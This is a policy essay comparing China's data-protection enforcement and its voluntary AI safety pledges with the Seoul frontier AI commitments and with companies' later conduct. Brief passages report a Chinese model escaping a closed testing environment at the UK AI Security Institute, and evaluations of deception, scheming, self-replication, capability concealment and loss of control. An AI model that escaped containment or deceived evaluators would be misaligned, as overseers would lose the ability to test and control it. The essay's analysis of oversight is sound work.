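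When a procuratorate learns that a department has misused data or failed to supervise others, it usually sends a formal suggestion before going to court. The Supreme People's Procuratorate published eleven such public-interest cases in April 2021. More than half concerned state bodies, and every department had complied with the suggestion. Most of the departments had failed to supervise others. For example, prosecutors in Zhejiang told a market regulator to investigate two companies that had illegally obtained information about pregnant women from hospitals.

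In other cases the department itself had mishandled the data. A county agricultural bureau in Jiangxi published a list of farm machinery subsidy recipients that included the identity numbers, addresses, bank accounts and phone numbers of more than a thousand farmers. It removed the details after prosecutors intervened. A state body in Zhenjiang made a similar mistake on its website. These cases show that the state is not exempt in practice, because prosecutors made public bodies change what they were doing. But as Jia observes, prosecutors typically discipline state bodies for publishing personal details by accident, not for intrusive surveillance.

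Prosecutors also choose which cases to bring. Article 70 of the PIPL lets only procuratorates, consumer organisations and organisations designated by the CAC sue on behalf of many people, so an independent group of citizens cannot bring such a suit against a police database. Jia sees the prosecutors' suits as a way for the central leadership to control local officials, which has long been difficult in so large a state.

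Another case of local abuse came to light in June 2022, when officials in Zhengzhou used the pandemic health-code app to stop a protest. They gave red codes, which barred people from travelling, to 1,317 citizens who might have come to the city to complain about frozen bank deposits. The authorities later punished officials for this deliberate, political misuse, so the state does not only correct accidents. But the punishment came from higher up in the same hierarchy and left the central government free to keep using the app for its own purposes.

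Individuals who sue over data that the authorities want to keep have done less well. A woman in Shandong sued a pharmacy to have her personal information deleted, but the court refused because local pandemic rules did not allow the pharmacy to delete it. In April 2023 the Beijing High People's Court ruled against someone who had sued a residents' committee, the lowest level of urban administration. It held that the Civil Code imposes no liability for handling personal information to protect the public interest. The court also refused to consider the claim under the PIPL because the law did not apply retroactively, although the CAC had applied it to earlier conduct when it fined DiDi.

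Critics face a similar limit. Lao Dongyan, a law professor at Tsinghua University, persuaded her neighbourhood committee to make face scans optional for entering her housing compound. She also opposed facial recognition in the Beijing subway, and wrote that she worried more about public authorities abusing her data than about companies doing so. In September 2022 the *South China Morning Post* reported that she had disappeared from Chinese social media. Her views on facial recognition may not have been the reason, since she had also criticised other policies. Still, she was treated very differently from Guo. The Party's own newspaper had praised Guo's lawsuit against a safari park.

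None of the cases Jia describes stopped a central ministry or security agency from using data it wanted. These bodies can often keep their work secret, so published cases may not include every internal correction. But those corrections protect people only as long as the leadership wants them to.

### The forecast of divergence since 2024

Li and Chen published their forecast in June 2024, and events in the two years since do not clearly support it. China has widened its exemptions for data exports in that time, bringing its rules for companies somewhat closer to the GDPR's. The Dior penalty shows that the Chinese authorities now enforce the remaining restrictions, but European regulators also enforce theirs, as they did against TikTok. The two systems differ more clearly in procedure. The Irish regulator had to give reasons that a court could examine, while the Chinese police did not announce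 Dior's penalty.

The compliance audits are also ambiguous. The GDPR requires organisations to be able to prove that they follow the law but sets no general schedule for audits. China's method is more prescriptive, although a European regulator would recognise its aim.

Chinese rules can move away from the GDPR while moving closer to other EU laws, and the new rules for large platforms are an example. In February 2026 eight government departments, including the CAC, issued measures for identifying platforms that have very large numbers of users under 18 and a significant influence on them. The measures took effect in April. According to Legal 500, more detailed rules on personal information were likely to follow for large platforms in general, including on the duty to set up independent supervisory bodies. The GDPR has no such categories of platform, but the EU's Digital Services Act also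 imposes extra duties on the largest ones. In 2021 EU Cyber Direct already saw a resemblance between China's plans for platforms and the European proposals of the time.

The predicted divergence from European practice has not yet clearly appeared in how the law is applied to companies. It would be hard to observe for the central state, because Chinese practice there was never close to Europe's. Chinese courts and regulators did not restrain the security services even at first.

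The idea of borrowed form and domestic substance accurately describes the PIPL's rules for state bodies, which resemble European rules on paper but depend on the government to enforce them against itself. The idea is too simple for the rules on companies. EU Cyber Direct considers much of what the PIPL does similar to the GDPR's role in protecting consumers, and the enforcement record supports this view. Chinese authorities have made companies pay fines, delete data and redesign thousands of apps, often to prevent the same harms that concern European regulators. They can do this without accepting any comparable limit on the central state, because it decides when the rules apply to its own agencies.

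## What the Chinese AI pledges took from the Seoul commitments

The Chinese AI Safety Commitments of December 2024 repeat many of the good practices that companies had accepted in Seoul seven months earlier. They omit the core of the Seoul text, a promise to define in advance when a model would be too dangerous and to hold back any model that reached that point. They contain more promises about data and infrastructure than the Seoul text does, and add a short clause on open-source models.

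The Seoul text, published by the UK and Republic of Korea governments, opens with a paragraph listing eight existing good practices, followed by eight numbered commitments on managing severe risks, internal accountability and transparency. It applies only to frontier AI. The China AI Industry Alliance's December pledges contain six commitments and cover AI models in general, with some additional tests for large ones. CnAISDA's bilingual version of July 2025 keeps the first five almost unchanged, so its Chinese wording can be used to compare those five with the Seoul text. The table compares the Seoul text with the December pledges.

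| Subject | Seoul commitments | Chinese commitments | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Red-teaming | Internal and external, for severe and novel threats | By a specialist team, before a release or update | Shared, with a different aim |
| Transparency | Model capabilities, limits and suitable uses; a published safety framework | Model functions, limits, suitable fields and risks; safety measures | Shared, without the framework |
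| Internal organisation | Assigned roles, responsibilities and resources | A named safety leader and a specialist team | Shared |
| Risk thresholds | Set them, explain them and act on them | Set "risk baselines" | Missing, with a weaker substitute |
| Data security | No specific promise | Training data, operational data and user privacy | Added |
| Infrastructure security | Protection of unreleased models | Monitoring, penetration tests and emergency plans | Changed and expanded |
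| Open source | Not mentioned | "Appropriate safety measures" | Added |
| Research | Risks of frontier AI to society | Risks in new applications such as AI agents | Shared, with different examples |
| Social problems | Use frontier AI on the world's greatest challenges | Use AI on the challenges facing society | Shared |

### Similar promises with different aims

Red-teaming means attacking a model to find out what harm it can do. The Seoul signatories promised to look for "severe and novel threats", using both their own testers and outside ones. The Chinese clause mentions neither outside testers nor severe threats. For large models, it focuses on testing general understanding, reasoning and decision-making, and performance in industry, education, healthcare, finance and law. Such tests should catch a chatbot that gives bad advice about a loan, but the clause does not require anyone to check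 whether a model could help design a pathogen. Singer writes that both sets of pledges use red-teaming to identify severe threats, which goes further than the Chinese wording.

The transparency promises are closer. The Seoul signatories promise to report a model's "capabilities, limitations, and domains of appropriate and inappropriate use". The Chinese signatories promise to disclose its functions, the fields it suits and its limitations. The English version of the Chinese pledges translates *gongneng* (功能) as "capabilities", although "functions" is more literal, so the two texts look slightly more alike in English than in Chinese. The Chinese text omits unsuitable uses but adds that companies will tell the public about risks, for example in service agreements.

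The Seoul commitments require companies to publish more than the Chinese pledges do. Each Seoul signatory had to publish a safety framework by the Paris summit and explain what part outsiders play in assessing its risks. Signatories of the Chinese pledges promise to disclose their safety measures, but they do not have to publish any particular document, and Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China* (2025) notes that the pledges have no timetable.

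Under the Seoul text, companies should also share some unpublished details with trusted bodies, including their home governments. Singer finds transparency towards governments in both texts, but the Chinese one refers only to "all stakeholders" and the public. The Chinese state hardly needs such a promise because, according to Concordia AI, the CAC's required filing already gives regulators access to a public chatbot before its release.

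The two texts differ little on internal organisation. The Chinese text is more specific about who is responsible, requiring each company to name a leader for AI safety, while the Seoul text adds that the work must have sufficient resources.

The last two practices on the Seoul list are researching the risks that frontier AI poses to society and using frontier AI to address the world's greatest challenges. The last Chinese commitment of December 2024 covers the same two subjects in the same order. Its examples of risk are bias, discrimination and "uncontrollable elements" in AI agents, which carry out tasks on their own, and embodied intelligence, such as robots. Concordia AI singles out this commitment as the one that matches international priorities.

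### Security, open source and what is missing

The security commitments in the two texts cover different things. The Seoul signatories promised to protect unreleased model weights, the numbers a model learns in training, from hackers and dishonest employees. Anyone who steals the weights can run the model without the developer's safeguards. The Chinese text does not mention weights. Under its third commitment, companies are to protect training data from poisoning, in which an attacker plants false or harmful material, and keep business secrets and users' private data out of the model's answers. Under the fourth, they are to monitor the hardware and software that AI systems run on, regularly simulate break-ins, and have an emergency procedure with clear responsibilities.

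The twelve-character promise on open source, *开源时采取相应的安全措施*, translates roughly as "when open-sourcing, take corresponding safety measures" and does not specify the measures. Singer points out that Chinese open-source models, such as DeepSeek's, are especially competitive abroad, which may explain why the pledges mention open source. The Seoul text does not mention it, but its thresholds apply to open releases as they do to any other.

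The December text leaves out three practices on the Seoul list: sharing information, rewarding outsiders who report vulnerabilities, and helping users recognise AI-generated audio and images. The last may have seemed unnecessary. CAICT's *人工智能安全治理蓝皮书* (2026), a report on AI safety governance by the think tank behind the pledges, treats labelling AI-generated content as part of a company's legal compliance.

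### Thresholds and baselines

Under the Seoul commitments, a company first sets the threshold at which a severe risk would be intolerable, explains how it chose it, and gives specific examples of what would reach it. It then checks how close its models are to the threshold and states which safeguards it will use to keep them below it. It may develop or deploy a model further only if it judges that the remaining risk would stay below the threshold. If no safeguard is enough, it must not develop or deploy the model at all. The UK government's press release on the agreement, *Historic first as companies spanning North America, Asia, Europe and Middle East*, put this last promise in its opening summary and stressed that a Chinese company had accepted it.

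Suppose a developer that signed the Seoul commitments sets its threshold at a model that gives an untrained person substantial help in making a biological weapon, and tests show that its new model can do this. The developer adds safeguards and tests again, and it has promised not to release the model unless the risk is now below the threshold. A company that had signed only the Chinese text would have to identify the risk and follow its own procedure for dealing with it. But the text does not specify what that procedure must achieve, so the company could release the model without breaking its word.

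The nearest Chinese equivalent to a threshold is the "risk baseline" (*安全风险基线*), which companies are to set according to their "actual needs". A baseline is usually a minimum standard for a product, while a threshold in the Seoul sense is a level of danger at which the developer must act. CAICT uses the Chinese word for several things. Its *人工智能风险治理报告* (2024), a report on AI risk governance, uses it for a Singaporean toolkit that developers use to test their models. The 2026 CAICT report applies it to security standards at the design stage and to OpenAI's safety framework, which, according to the report, allows the release only of models with medium risk or less.

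The OpenAI example works as a threshold, although it isn't called one. A Chinese company could therefore set a baseline that worked like a Seoul threshold and say it was keeping its pledge. It could also say so if it set a minimum score on a test of ordinary reliability.

### Whether the wording came from Seoul

Singer concludes that the Seoul commitments probably inspired the Chinese pledges directly, citing their similar content and "sometimes identical language". Under the test used for the PIPL, a feature is evidence of borrowing if it was unique to the foreign model, new to China, and appeared there later than in the foreign model. For two of the clauses, this test gives a more mixed result.

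Timing is the only evidence that the Chinese pledges took red-teaming from the Seoul commitments. Seven American companies had promised it to the White House in July 2023, according to the Center for AI Safety's *Leading AI Companies Join White House's Voluntary Commitment to Enhance AI Safety*. The Chinese alliance was also already familiar with the idea of attacking models. In April 2024, a month before Seoul, CAICT and the AIIA launched a safety benchmark, for which they collected more than 80 templates for attacking a model through its prompts, according to the 2024 CAICT report. The Chinese pledges would probably have included red-teaming even without the Seoul summit.

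The promise to use AI on society's problems is better evidence of borrowing. It is odd in a safety pledge, because deploying more AI does not make AI safer, and in both texts it comes straight after research on risks. Two groups of drafters are unlikely to have arrived at that combination independently. But the promise also appears in the White House's *Ensuring Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy AI* (2023), and the eight practices on the Seoul list follow that document in the same order and often in the same words. The American list ends with "society's greatest challenges", which Seoul changed to "the world's". The Chinese text also refers to society, so on this point it is slightly closer to the American list.

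The December pledges may also have drawn on domestic sources, such as the AIIA's earlier industry pledge or the AI Safety Governance Framework, which TC260 (2024), a Chinese cybersecurity standards committee, had issued that September. According to Concordia AI, the framework discusses the misuse of AI in biology and cyberattacks, as well as the loss of human control. The December pledges include less about such dangers than the framework does.

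The pledges provide little evidence for the test because they are short and, unlike the PIPL, have few detailed clauses and no published record of changes between drafts. AI companies in many countries were also using the same vocabulary by 2024. The test still shows that the Chinese text very likely drew on the family of pledges that began in Washington, but it cannot show which of those pledges the drafters used or why they left anything out.

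CAICT says in its 2026 report that it researched and drafted the pledges through the AIIA. Its 2024 report, published in the same month as the pledges, describes the Seoul commitments, including the "risk thresholds" (*风险阈值*) and the promise to pause development and deployment when the risk is too great. It also covers the White House commitments, which it says sixteen companies had signed by November 2024. CAICT therefore knew about the thresholds when it drafted pledges that left them out, though it does not say that it used the Seoul commitments as a model.

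### Why the pledges have no thresholds

Singer suggests an economic reason. The Chinese government wants AI to raise growth and is trying to show that it welcomes the industry after its pandemic-era crackdown on technology companies. Fixed red lines could look like a return to overregulation. The preamble to the pledges fits this reading, since it presents safety as support for "high-quality development" and the pledges as a way to seize new opportunities.

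However, CAICT's 2024 report advises companies to consider postponing or cancelling the deployment of a system if it poses a high-priority risk that they cannot soon reduce. CAICT may have been comfortable giving this advice, which commits companies to nothing, but not with a public promise that can be held against them.

CAICT may instead have mainly turned its existing advice into pledges. The 2024 report divides the technical risks of AI into data, algorithms and models, software, and infrastructure, and recommends a specialist team under a senior leader. The first four commitments cover almost exactly the same topics. If so, the long clauses on data and infrastructure come from how CAICT usually divides the subject, and CAICT added items from the Western lists where they fitted.

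The range of signatories supports this explanation. They include the state telecoms operators, the facial recognition company Megvii and the security company 360, as well as the developers of China's best-known language models. Every signatory has data and servers to protect, but a threshold for catastrophic capabilities would have had little relevance to a company with no plans to build the most capable models.

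If this were the whole explanation, CAICT could have written thresholds only for the strongest developers, just as it wrote extra tests for large models. It did not do so in December 2024 or in the July 2025 revision. That counts somewhat in Singer's favour, but both explanations could be partly right, and there is no direct evidence from the drafters for either.

### A Chinese version first

Singer also says the pledges fit a longer pattern. China often launches a domestic initiative in the Communist Party's own language shortly before it joins an international one, because a policy needs Chinese roots to stay legitimate at home. His main example is the Global AI Governance Initiative, which Xi Jinping announced in October 2023, two weeks before China signed the Bletchley Declaration. He adds that China treats the two as complementary and often praises the declaration.

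The AI pledges fit this pattern only in part. Zhipu signed the Seoul commitments before the Chinese pledges existed. But MiniMax and 01.ai signed the Chinese pledges first, which is the order Singer describes. He had written in January that the domestic pledges might lead more Chinese companies to sign the international ones. Those two did, but DeepSeek, Alibaba, Tencent and the other large developers did not.

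If China restates foreign commitments in its own terms so that it can accept them, new phrases such as "AI for good" do not necessarily mean different aims. Rewording cannot explain the missing thresholds, however, because CAICT already had a Chinese term for them and used it in its report.

### The 2025 version

Companies had signed the December text, but CnAISDA's member institutions launched the July 2025 framework. AI Frontiers' *Is China Serious About AI Safety?* reports that DeepSeek and some other important companies were "conspicuously absent" from this second round. Their absence is weak evidence of their views, because CnAISDA's published text doesn't list company signatories. CAICT announced that it would work with the signatory companies to put the framework into practice through disclosure and testing.

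The sixth commitment changed more than the others. In the December version, signatories promised to assess bias, discrimination and "uncontrollable elements" in agents and embodied intelligence. The July version replaces that sentence with a promise to study how people might abuse AI in frontier fields and to prevent its misuse in high-risk settings. This brings the text closer to the Seoul commitments on misuse, which the Seoul signatories must consider in their risk assessments. But it also removes the only words in the December text that pointed towards a loss of control over AI.

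The new seventh commitment, on international cooperation, includes sharing experience in identifying, assessing and preventing risks, which partly restores the promise on information sharing that was missing in December. It also promises training and public education to narrow the gap between those who can use AI and those who cannot. The Seoul commitments have no equivalent, but the training and education pledge is consistent with helping other countries build AI capacity, which Concordia AI describes as a priority of Chinese diplomacy. The clause on risk baselines stayed the same.

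The 2026 CAICT report, published in January, counts 22 signatories to the original pledges and mentions no version later than the July framework. Its summary of the Seoul commitments omits the thresholds and pauses that the 2024 report included, and says that companies promised to complete specified tests before releasing a model. Yet it also advises companies to set "risk criteria" for frontier dangers, which determine how much risk they will accept, so CAICT's advice has moved towards thresholds even though the pledges have not.

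### The Shanghai framework

Concordia AI and the state-backed Shanghai AI Laboratory published a Frontier AI Risk Management Framework with thresholds to coincide with the conference where CAICT presented the July pledges. AI Frontiers describes the framework as a detailed process for monitoring and managing the risks of frontier systems.

The framework uses two kinds of limit, a yellow line that gives early warning and a red line that marks an intolerable risk. Developers can deploy a model below the yellow line as usual, with continued monitoring. If a model falls between the two lines, they need stronger safeguards and tighter control over who can use it. Above the red line, they should suspend development, deployment or both. The framework therefore sets a level of danger in advance and a consequence for reaching it, which the pledges do not.

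The two organisations also tested Chinese and foreign models against the framework. Their technical report covers seven areas, including cyberattacks, biological and chemical risks, deception and self-replication. They found no model above a red line, but could not rule out that most had passed the yellow line for biological and chemical risks. According to AI Frontiers, China had previously done little work on several of these dangers. The laboratory also borrowed its testing software, Inspect, from the UK's AI safety institute.

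The framework does not bind the companies that signed the pledges. The laboratory is not one of the seventeen original signatories, and the July text does not refer to the framework's lines. But the laboratory helped present that text, so the presenters had a domestic model for thresholds available and kept the vaguer baselines.

Other Chinese institutions have endorsed limits of this kind. CnAISDA's founding document, quoted by AI Frontiers, supports "early warning thresholds" for systems that could pose catastrophic or existential risks. Concordia AI records that Premier Li Qiang called human control over AI a red line at the World Economic Forum in Davos in January 2024. So thresholds are acceptable in Chinese research and diplomacy, but the domestic pledges do not commit companies to adopting them.

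## What companies did after signing

The Chinese pledges do not commit companies to thresholds, but a company can do more or less than it promised. Companies' conduct on both sides can be compared on five points: whether a company has published a safety framework, whether the framework includes thresholds, whether the company reports tests for dangerous capabilities when it releases a model, whether outsiders evaluate its models, and whether it has said what happens if a model passes a threshold.

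The Seoul signatories promised all five in some form. DeepSeek, Alibaba and Tencent signed only the Chinese text, so they can fall short on frameworks and thresholds without breaking a promise. Zhipu, now called Z.ai, signed both the Seoul and Chinese texts, and is the only one of the four that had promised to publish a framework by February 2025.

### Frameworks and thresholds

The number of companies with a frontier safety framework more than doubled in 2025, to at least 12, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*. Chinese signatories of the Seoul commitments contributed little to that growth. In October 2025, AI Frontiers called compliance with the commitments patchy worldwide and wrote that none of the Chinese signatories had fulfilled them.

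The broadest comparison since then is the *AI Safety Index* (2026), published in July by the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on the risks of advanced AI. Its staff collected evidence on nine companies up to 3 June 2026, using company documents, press reports, outside benchmarks and a survey. Seven independent experts then graded the companies in six areas, covering 37 indicators, and the institute averaged their grades on a scale from 0 (F) to 4.0 (A). The table gives the overall result and the grades in the two areas closest to the five points. "Risk assessment" covers tests for dangerous capabilities and testing by outsiders.

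| Company | Pledges signed | Framework published | Risk assessment | Safety frameworks | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Seoul | Yes | C+ | B- | C+ (2.66) |
| OpenAI | Seoul | Yes | C+ | C+ | C (2.28) |
| Google DeepMind | Seoul (as Google) | Yes | C+ | C | C (2.01) |
| Meta | Seoul | Yes | D+ | C- | D+ (1.32) |
| Zhipu (Z.ai) | Both | No | F | D- | D- (0.88) |
| Alibaba Cloud | Chinese (as Alibaba) | No | F | D- | D- (0.87) |
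| xAI | Seoul | Yes | D- | D | F (0.65) |
| DeepSeek | Chinese | No | F | F | F (0.47) |
| Mistral | Seoul | No full framework | F | F | F (0.33) |

None of the three Chinese companies had published a framework or the thresholds called for in the Seoul commitments. Zhipu had promised to do so and was 16 months past the deadline. Mistral, which signed the same text on the same day as Zhipu, came last overall, and the institute likewise urged it to publish a full framework. The reviewers gave Zhipu and Alibaba a D- for frameworks, though neither company had one, because they thought Chinese regulation partly served the same purpose.

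The index did not grade Tencent. Mint's *As US giants OpenAI and Anthropic warn about risks* describes a Tencent safety framework that covers data, algorithms and operations. The Chinese pledges cover largely the same subjects. Mint does not mention a capability level at which Tencent would act.

The grades measure disclosure as much as safety. The institute acknowledges that it relies mainly on public information and cannot easily tell a company with poor practices from one that says little about good ones. Zhipu helped fill the gaps by answering the survey, but Alibaba, DeepSeek, xAI and Mistral did not answer it, according to Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026). The institute also let each reviewer decide how to weight the indicators. One indicator records whether a company endorsed an October 2025 statement calling for a ban on superintelligence,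 which reflects agreement with a campaign more than how the company handles its models.

The reviewers considered Zhipu more open than its Chinese peers and credited it with some useful arrangements for responding to incidents. Alibaba did better than they expected on safety benchmarks and disclosed more than its peers about its models' tendency to misbehave. But the reviewers criticised all three Chinese companies for deferring to government guidance on the most extreme risks, calling this "complete passivity".

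### Safety tests published with a release

In October 2026 the American research firm SemiAnalysis published a count of the safety results that Chinese developers release with their models. According to The Indian Express' *China AI developers publish safety tests for just 3.6% of model releases*, SemiAnalysis examined 857 models released between 2021 and 15 September 2026 by nine companies, including DeepSeek, Alibaba, Tencent and Zhipu. It could match a published safety result to the specific model in 31 cases, or 3.6 per cent. Only nine of those models had such a result at or before launch.

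SemiAnalysis counted a result only if it contained a figure or a substantive finding, such as one on harmful answers, privacy, refusals or dangerous capabilities. A general claim to have tested a model did not qualify. According to Arab48's *فجوة إفصاح في اختبارات سلامة الذكاء الاصطناعي بالصين* (2026), the researchers read model cards, release notes and technical reports, and did not apply a main model's results to its other sizes and versions. A company that tested one model thoroughly and released it in eight sizes could therefore be counted as having one disclosure and seven gaps. SemiAnalysis warned against ranking companies by their percentages because companies name and divide their models differently.

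The 3.6 per cent figure is also a poor measure of compliance. The count starts three years before either set of pledges existed, and 116 of the 857 models were research models rather than products. SemiAnalysis gave no comparable figure for American developers, who have published safety reports for some of their major launches but also release many smaller models.

Another of its findings is that no major Chinese developer had released a frontier text model with published tests covering all three main dangers: cyberattacks, biology and loss of control. This finding is more useful because it doesn't depend on how versions are counted. Anthropic, by contrast, publishes evaluations of whether its frontier models can do AI research autonomously or scheme against their developers. The Future of Life Institute's reviewers considered these evaluations solid.

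The evidence establishes only that DeepSeek, Alibaba and Tencent had not published what most of the large American developers publish. Neither finding proves that Chinese companies skip the tests. DeepSeek says it evaluates safety, attacks its own models to find weaknesses and has internal systems for managing risk. The Chinese pledges require such red-teaming but don't require companies to publish the results, so DeepSeek may have kept its promise on this point, though outsiders can't check.

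Chinese developers have less excuse for not running such tests now than in 2024, when a company whose models lagged far behind the leaders might reasonably have thought them premature. *Red Lines*, an American think-tank report of June 2026 that treats Chinese AI as a threat to national security, counts at least seven Chinese developers with formidable systems for coding, reasoning and carrying out tasks, all released with open weights.

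### A delayed release by Zhipu

Zhipu came closest to following the Seoul procedure in August 2026, two months after the institute stopped collecting evidence. It announced that its new model, GLM-5.3, was so good at finding and exploiting security flaws that it would hold back the weights for two weeks. Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026) reports that Zhipu meant to use the time to test and strengthen its safeguards. During those two weeks, only selected security partners had access to the model, in controlled environments.

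Zhipu also published test results for GLM-5.3. The model scored 84.5 per cent on CyberGym, a benchmark of how well a model finds known vulnerabilities, ahead of Anthropic's Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. On ExploitBench, which tests whether a model can turn real vulnerabilities into working attacks, it trailed only those two among the models Zhipu tested. These are dangerous-capability results, but they are also advertising, because Zhipu had trained the model specifically to get better at this work and presented the release as a service to defenders.

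The delay satisfies some of the five points. Zhipu reported a dangerous capability, let outsiders examine the model and changed its release because of what the model could do. But Axios describes a fixed waiting period that no test result would have extended, whereas a Seoul threshold could have kept the weights private for longer. Zhipu also acknowledged that it could not control how people changed or used the model once the weights were public.

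*GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*, a DeepLearning.AI article, contrasts Zhipu's temporary limits with the longer restrictions at OpenAI and Anthropic, which both require organisations to register before using the models most capable of exploiting security flaws. A developer that keeps its weights can tighten access later if it finds a new danger, but an open-weight developer has to put nearly all the protection in place before release. This makes a threshold fixed in advance more valuable for open-weight models.

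### Disclosure and testing in China

CAICT, the think tank that drafted the Chinese pledges, has tried to follow up on them. In July 2025, seven months after signing, DeepSeek and other large signatories reportedly described how they had carried out the pledges, and CAICT put the material on its website. If this account is right, the companies' absence from the second version of the pledges means even less than it seemed to, because that version was a plan for further work and nobody had yet asked them to sign it. But their disclosures were self-reports, and a company can describe its safety team and procedures at length without reporting how any particular model performed.

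CAICT's tests are stronger evidence because someone other than the developer runs them. Companies register for its safety assessments, and CAICT issues certificates and publicises results. It invited companies to join the first round of 2026, according to *CAICT launches 2026 AI Safety Evaluations* in ChinAI, a newsletter that translates Chinese writing on AI. But CAICT also drafts the pledges and acts as the alliance's secretariat, so it has reasons to make the members it certifies look good. Companies that expect to do badly also need not register.

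CAICT has nevertheless published unflattering findings. Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #24* reports that CAICT evaluated coding models and found that most lacked sufficient safeguards against misuse for cyberattacks. At the time, CAICT ranked the loss of human control over very advanced AI as a medium-to-low priority because it thought this unlikely to happen soon. Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #26* describes how CAICT then extended its safety benchmark to frontier risks, including deception, loss of control and dangerous misuse. Chinese testers therefore now examine several of the dangers that the Seoul text addressed, although the pledges still do not commit companies to doing so.

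Concordia AI runs a separate Frontier AI Risk Monitoring Platform, which tests models directly instead of grading what companies publish. For the first quarter of 2026, Concordia AI found that safeguards against misuse were improving while safety against loss of control stagnated. In August it reported that its risk indices had risen severalfold and that multiple models had crossed a key threshold. Concordia AI set that threshold, so developers whose models cross it face no consequences unless they choose to impose them on themselves.

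Open weights also allow foreigners to test Chinese models without the developer's permission. In August 2026 Kimi K3, made by the Chinese company Moonshot, escaped a closed testing environment at the UK's AI Security Institute, according to The Standard's *How China is preparing for the risk of AI escaping human control*. Such tests reveal a lot about the models, but a company gets no credit for evaluations that it neither arranged nor considered before release.

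### Western promises since Seoul

Most of the large American signatories published frameworks, but several have since weakened the most demanding promise in them. Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, first published in 2023, committed the company to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards. Version 3.0, in effect since 24 February 2026, dropped that commitment. That month, Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* reported that Anthropic would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. The new policy relies instead on published safety roadmaps and risk reports.

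The Seoul promise to hold back a model that is too dangerous contains no exception for competition. There is a serious argument for allowing one, because if a careful company stops alone, a less careful one may build the same system a few months later, and the pause will have made nobody safer. But an exception that applies when a rival is close would release companies from the promise when they are most tempted to hurry.

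The Future of Life Institute found that OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta, like Anthropic, had weakened or abandoned pledges to pause unilaterally, some by adding conditions about what competitors do. Its reviewers called this a "moving goalpost". They still ranked these four companies above the other five, largely because the four publish and test more.

The consequences that remain in the frameworks are often uncertain. OpenAI's leadership can override its Safety Advisory Group. It is unclear which internal body at Google DeepMind could stop a deployment against executives' wishes. xAI's framework sets numerical thresholds, but the reviewers found no procedure connecting a breach to a release decision, so it lacks the promise called for in the Seoul text. A published framework can therefore be nearly as vague about consequences as the Chinese baselines.

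In 2026 Anthropic and OpenAI announced, within days of each other, that they endorsed the option of slowing or pausing frontier development. Google DeepMind's chief executive said he would support a pause too. All three made their support conditional on several well-funded companies in several countries, including the United States and China, stopping at the same time on terms that others could verify. None of the three companies promised to stop first, and the institute notes that they did not say what would trigger or end a pause. In Seoul each company had promised to act on its own judgment of its own model, but by 2026 the leading American companies had made a pause depend partly on Chinese developers, most of which had never promised to pause.

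### Which promises became law

Some of the Seoul promises have become legal duties in the EU. Since August 2025, its AI Act has required companies that offer general-purpose models with "systemic risk" to assess and reduce those risks, report serious incidents and protect the models against theft. The Act presumes systemic risk when a model's training used more than 10²⁵ computing operations. These duties apply to anyone who puts such a model on the EU market, wherever they are based and even if the model's weights are open. A Chinese developer may therefore have to give European authorities a risk assessment that it is not required to give the Chinese public.

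A voluntary Code of Practice sets out one way to comply with the Act. Signatories undertake to write a safety framework, set criteria in advance for acceptable risk, and proceed only if a model meets them. This is close to the Seoul procedure, but each company sets its own criteria and may show compliance by other means.

American states have concentrated on disclosure. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires the largest frontier developers to publish a safety framework, follow it, and report on new models when they release them. They must also report critical safety incidents to the state, which can seek penalties of up to $1 million per violation. But the law lets a developer weaken its framework if it publishes the new version and its reasons within 30 days, so a company could drop a pledge to pause, as Anthropic did, and still comply.

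New York's RAISE Act also imposes duties on frontier developers and takes effect on 1 January 2027, according to Mondaq. The Future of Life Institute lists Illinois's SB 315 alongside these two laws as imposing current or upcoming obligations. It notes that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI published fuller frameworks as American and European deadlines approached. Some of the disclosure that looks like adherence to the Seoul commitments is therefore preparation for legal compliance.

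The American government has also stopped a release without using any company's framework. Anthropic released Fable 5 in June 2026, and within days the Commerce Department ordered it suspended under an export-control directive, citing national security. Similar restrictions later applied to OpenAI's Sol model.

China amended its Cybersecurity Law in October 2025, adding an article on AI that took effect in January 2026. The article commits the state to supporting research and computing infrastructure, improving ethical norms, and strengthening risk monitoring and safety supervision. The whole article describes what the state will do, and Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #23* finds no new binding duties for developers in it. Regulators may still use it as a basis for detailed rules.

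China's binding rules mostly concern what an application does to its users. The final rules on AI companions, for example, forbid companies from offering virtual partners or family members to minors. Concordia AI's *China bans AI partners for minors and lays out AI agent threats* notes that regulators strengthened the protection of children and removed requirements that would have been hard for the industry to meet at scale. Neither these rules nor the required filing with the CAC obliges a company to publish an assessment of whether its model could help someone build a weapon.

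The official documents that do discuss such dangers have less force. The AI Safety Governance Framework 2.0, released in September 2025 under the CAC's guidance, covers the misuse of AI to make biological, chemical, radiological and nuclear weapons. Alibaba and Huawei were among the contributors. In *How China Views AI Risks and What to do About Them*, Sheehan and Singer (2025) stress that the framework is not binding but could preview technical standards and possibly regulation. A new version, released on 14 September 2026, warns that models may deceive evaluators, conceal their capabilities or acquire resources without permission, but SemiAnalysis finds no mandatory duties in it that depend on a model's capabilities.

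The rules on AI agents have gone furthest. In May 2026 the CAC, the economic planning agency and the industry ministry named "operational loss of control" as a security risk and called on developers to get better at detecting, blocking and recovering from improper behaviour by agents. The Standard reports that the rules require this, but Mint calls them guidelines, so their legal force is less clear than that of the companion rules. China has also begun drafting a mandatory national standard for agent safety, which Brian Tse, the head of Concordia AI, says would be the first of its kind in the world. If the final text includes tests that a developer must pass before release, a Chinese company could face a stricter duty on agents than California imposes, without having signed any promise about them.

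### How much of the gap is peculiar to China

Zhipu and Mistral are the fairest comparison because they made the same promise on the same day. Neither had delivered a full framework by June 2026, and Mistral's overall grade was lower than Zhipu's. A missing framework is therefore not enough to show a specifically Chinese attitude to international pledges. A weak link between thresholds and consequences is not enough either, since xAI, a US company, published thresholds without linking them to consequences.

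The lack of public test results is more specific to China. The country's best-known developers don't publish them, while the largest American companies generally publish some for their main models. Part of the reason may be that Chinese companies have less to gain from publishing. They already deal with the regulator through the filing system, and neither the pledges nor Chinese law calls for public results. In the United States, customers and journalists ask companies for results, and state laws now call for them too.

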